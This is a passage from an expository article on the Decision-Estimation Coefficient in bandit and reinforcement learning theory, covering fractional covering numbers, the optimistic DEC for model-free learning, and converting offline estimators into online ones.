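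Different choices of prior, divergence and Q recover the methods of Le Cam, Assouad and Fano. The DEC bound follows from using squared Hellinger distance, a prior on one well-chosen model, and ghost data from runs under the reference model. For linear bandits, Chen and colleagues combined the method with an existing bound on the information that T rounds can provide, and showed that the PAC risk is at least of order d/√T, which corresponds to the correct d²/Δ² rounds.

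The method also leads to a quantile version of the DEC, which replaces the expected shortfall with the level that the shortfall reaches with probability δ. For every algorithm, there is a model under which, with probability at least δ/2, the risk is at least the quantile PAC DEC at a radius of order √(δ/T). This bound holds for any non-negative loss, so it also covers tasks such as estimating the model. For reward maximization, it implies, up to constants, the lower bound that the constrained PAC DEC gives.

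### The fractional covering number

To measure the difficulty of estimation separately, Chen and colleagues introduced the fractional covering number:

N(ℳ, Δ) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of 1 / p(g(M, π) ≤ Δ)

The learner chooses a distribution p over decisions before it has any data. The denominator of N is the probability that a decision drawn from p is within Δ of the best one under M, where M is the model that makes this probability smallest. For 100 arms, the uniform distribution gives N ≤ 100. For linear bandits, log N is at least proportional to the dimension d.

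If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every model and some reference model is bounded by a constant, any algorithm needs at least about log N(ℳ, 2Δ) rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, N(ℳ, Δ/2)/Δ² rounds are enough, because the learner can draw slightly more than N decisions from p and treat them as the arms of an ordinary bandit. With high probability, at least one of them is nearly optimal.

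Together, these two bounds show that a structured bandit with Gaussian noise is learnable in finite time exactly when N is finite for every Δ > 0. The noise is essential, since Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang showed in 2023 that the learnability of some noiseless bandit classes can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. The characterization is, however, a very coarse guide to rates. If N is one million at the relevant scales and Δ = 0.1, the lower bound is roughly a dozen rounds and the upper bound is roughly 100 million. Neither bound can be improved in terms of N alone, since ordinary bandits nearly attain the upper bound and log N is of order d for linear bandits.

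Combining N with the DEC gives much closer bounds. Under the same assumption on the divergence and a growth condition on the DEC, the number of rounds is

- at least of order max{ T_DEC(ℳ), log N(ℳ, 2Δ) }
- at most of order T_DEC(co(ℳ)) · log N(ℳ, Δ/2)

up to logarithms. For a convex class, the two DEC terms are equal. The upper bound is then a product of two quantities whose maximum is the lower bound, so it is at most about the square of the lower bound. This is the sense in which Chen and colleagues closed the gap "up to polynomial factors" for convex classes.

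The new upper bound differs between the two earlier examples. It is about 46,000 rounds for 100 unrelated arms, because log 100 is only 4.6, and about 1,000,000 for the linear bandit. But the combined lower bound for the linear bandit is still 10,000, because it uses the larger of two terms rather than their product. Proving the sharper d² bound requires the separate information argument.

The fractional covering number N can also be far smaller than the old estimation term. For bandits whose reward function is concave in d dimensions, the logarithm of the number of models needed to cover the class grows exponentially in d, whereas log N grows about linearly. For classes that are not convex, the upper bound contains the DEC of the convex hull, and in general this is unavoidable. For some classes of decision processes with hidden states, the required number of rounds cannot be bounded by a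 polynomial in T_DEC(ℳ) and the logarithm of the number of policies.

### Estimating less than the full model

The estimation term also depends on what the algorithm estimates. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023), Foster, Golowich and colleagues looked for a way to estimate only value functions, without the transition probabilities that Hellinger distance requires. The obvious replacement for Hellinger distance, a measure of how badly a value function fits the observed rewards and transitions, can make the DEC grow exponentially with the horizon H. Even with two states and two actions, the DEC can be at least of order 2^H/γ, until it reaches a constant.

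Their solution was to bias the estimator towards models or value functions that promise a high reward. If f(M, π) is again the average reward and π̄ is the best decision under the estimate M̄, the optimistic DEC is

min over p, max over M in ℳ, of E[ f(M̄, π̄) − f(M, π) − γ · D(M̄, M) ]

with π drawn from p and M̄ from the estimator's distribution. The original game compares the learner's reward with the optimum under nature's model, whereas this one uses the optimum under the estimate. The difference between the true and estimated optimum, divided by γ, moves into the estimation error, and the bias keeps it small. In the example with two states and two actions, the coefficient falls to order H/γ. At H = 20, this replaces a factor of about a million with 20.

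For bilinear classes in a fixed environment, this gave the first regret bounds for model-free reinforcement learning with Estimation-to-Decisions. The bounds scale as T^(3/4) in the on-policy case and T^(5/6) in general, and they depend on the logarithm of the number of value functions, not models. Other algorithms already had guarantees for bilinear classes, so the advance was to bring these classes into the DEC framework. The rates are slow partly because the error measure squares an average. A single trajectory gives a biased estimate of this square, so the learner has to play each distribution for a batch of episodes. With Bellman completeness, the on-policy rate improves to T^(2/3).

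Foster and colleagues also proved that optimism does not help with symmetric divergences. For squared Hellinger distance, the optimistic and original DECs agree up to constant factors in γ and terms of order 1/γ. Optimism's gain in the model-free case depends on an asymmetric measure of error, so optimism cannot remove log|ℳ| from the general bound.

### Using offline estimators

Estimation can also be computationally demanding. E2D and E2D+ need an online estimator, which must predict well for decisions the learner has yet to choose. Vovk's method does this but keeps a separate weight for every model. Standard offline methods such as maximum likelihood often need much less computation, but they guarantee a good fit only on the decisions already in the data. In 2024, Foster, Han and colleagues asked in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* whether a learner can turn an offline estimator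 into an online one. In their setting, the learner sees the past decisions and the offline estimates but not the outcomes.

Statistically, offline estimators can be converted into online ones. The conversion algorithm keeps every model consistent with all past offline estimates and predicts with one chosen at random. If each offline estimate has total error at most β on past data, the online error is at most of order (β + 1) · log|ℳ|, where ℳ is the model class, and for some classes no method can do substantially better. For a finite class, β is typically about log|ℳ|, so the conversion can square the estimation term. With log|ℳ| = 10, the online error is of order 100 instead of 10. Offline estimators are therefore enough for near-optimal regret in principle, but they do not close the remaining gap.

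The conversion also needs a record of earlier rounds. Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm using only the latest offline estimate can have an error proportional to the number of models rather than to its logarithm. Storing all the earlier estimates does not help if the algorithm discards the decisions they were based on.

No polynomial-time method can convert offline estimators into online ones for every class if one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. For some classes with efficient offline estimators, any such conversion has an online error of at least T/4. However, these hard cases involve predicting labels with an arbitrary offline estimator, while E2D needs estimates of probability distributions. An efficient conversion for distributions exists whenever an efficient online estimator does, provided the ratios between the models' densities are bounded.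 The learner draws simulated outcomes from the offline estimates and feeds them to the online estimator in place of the real data. In a typical case, the resulting error grows like √T, compared with log T for the online estimator on real data.
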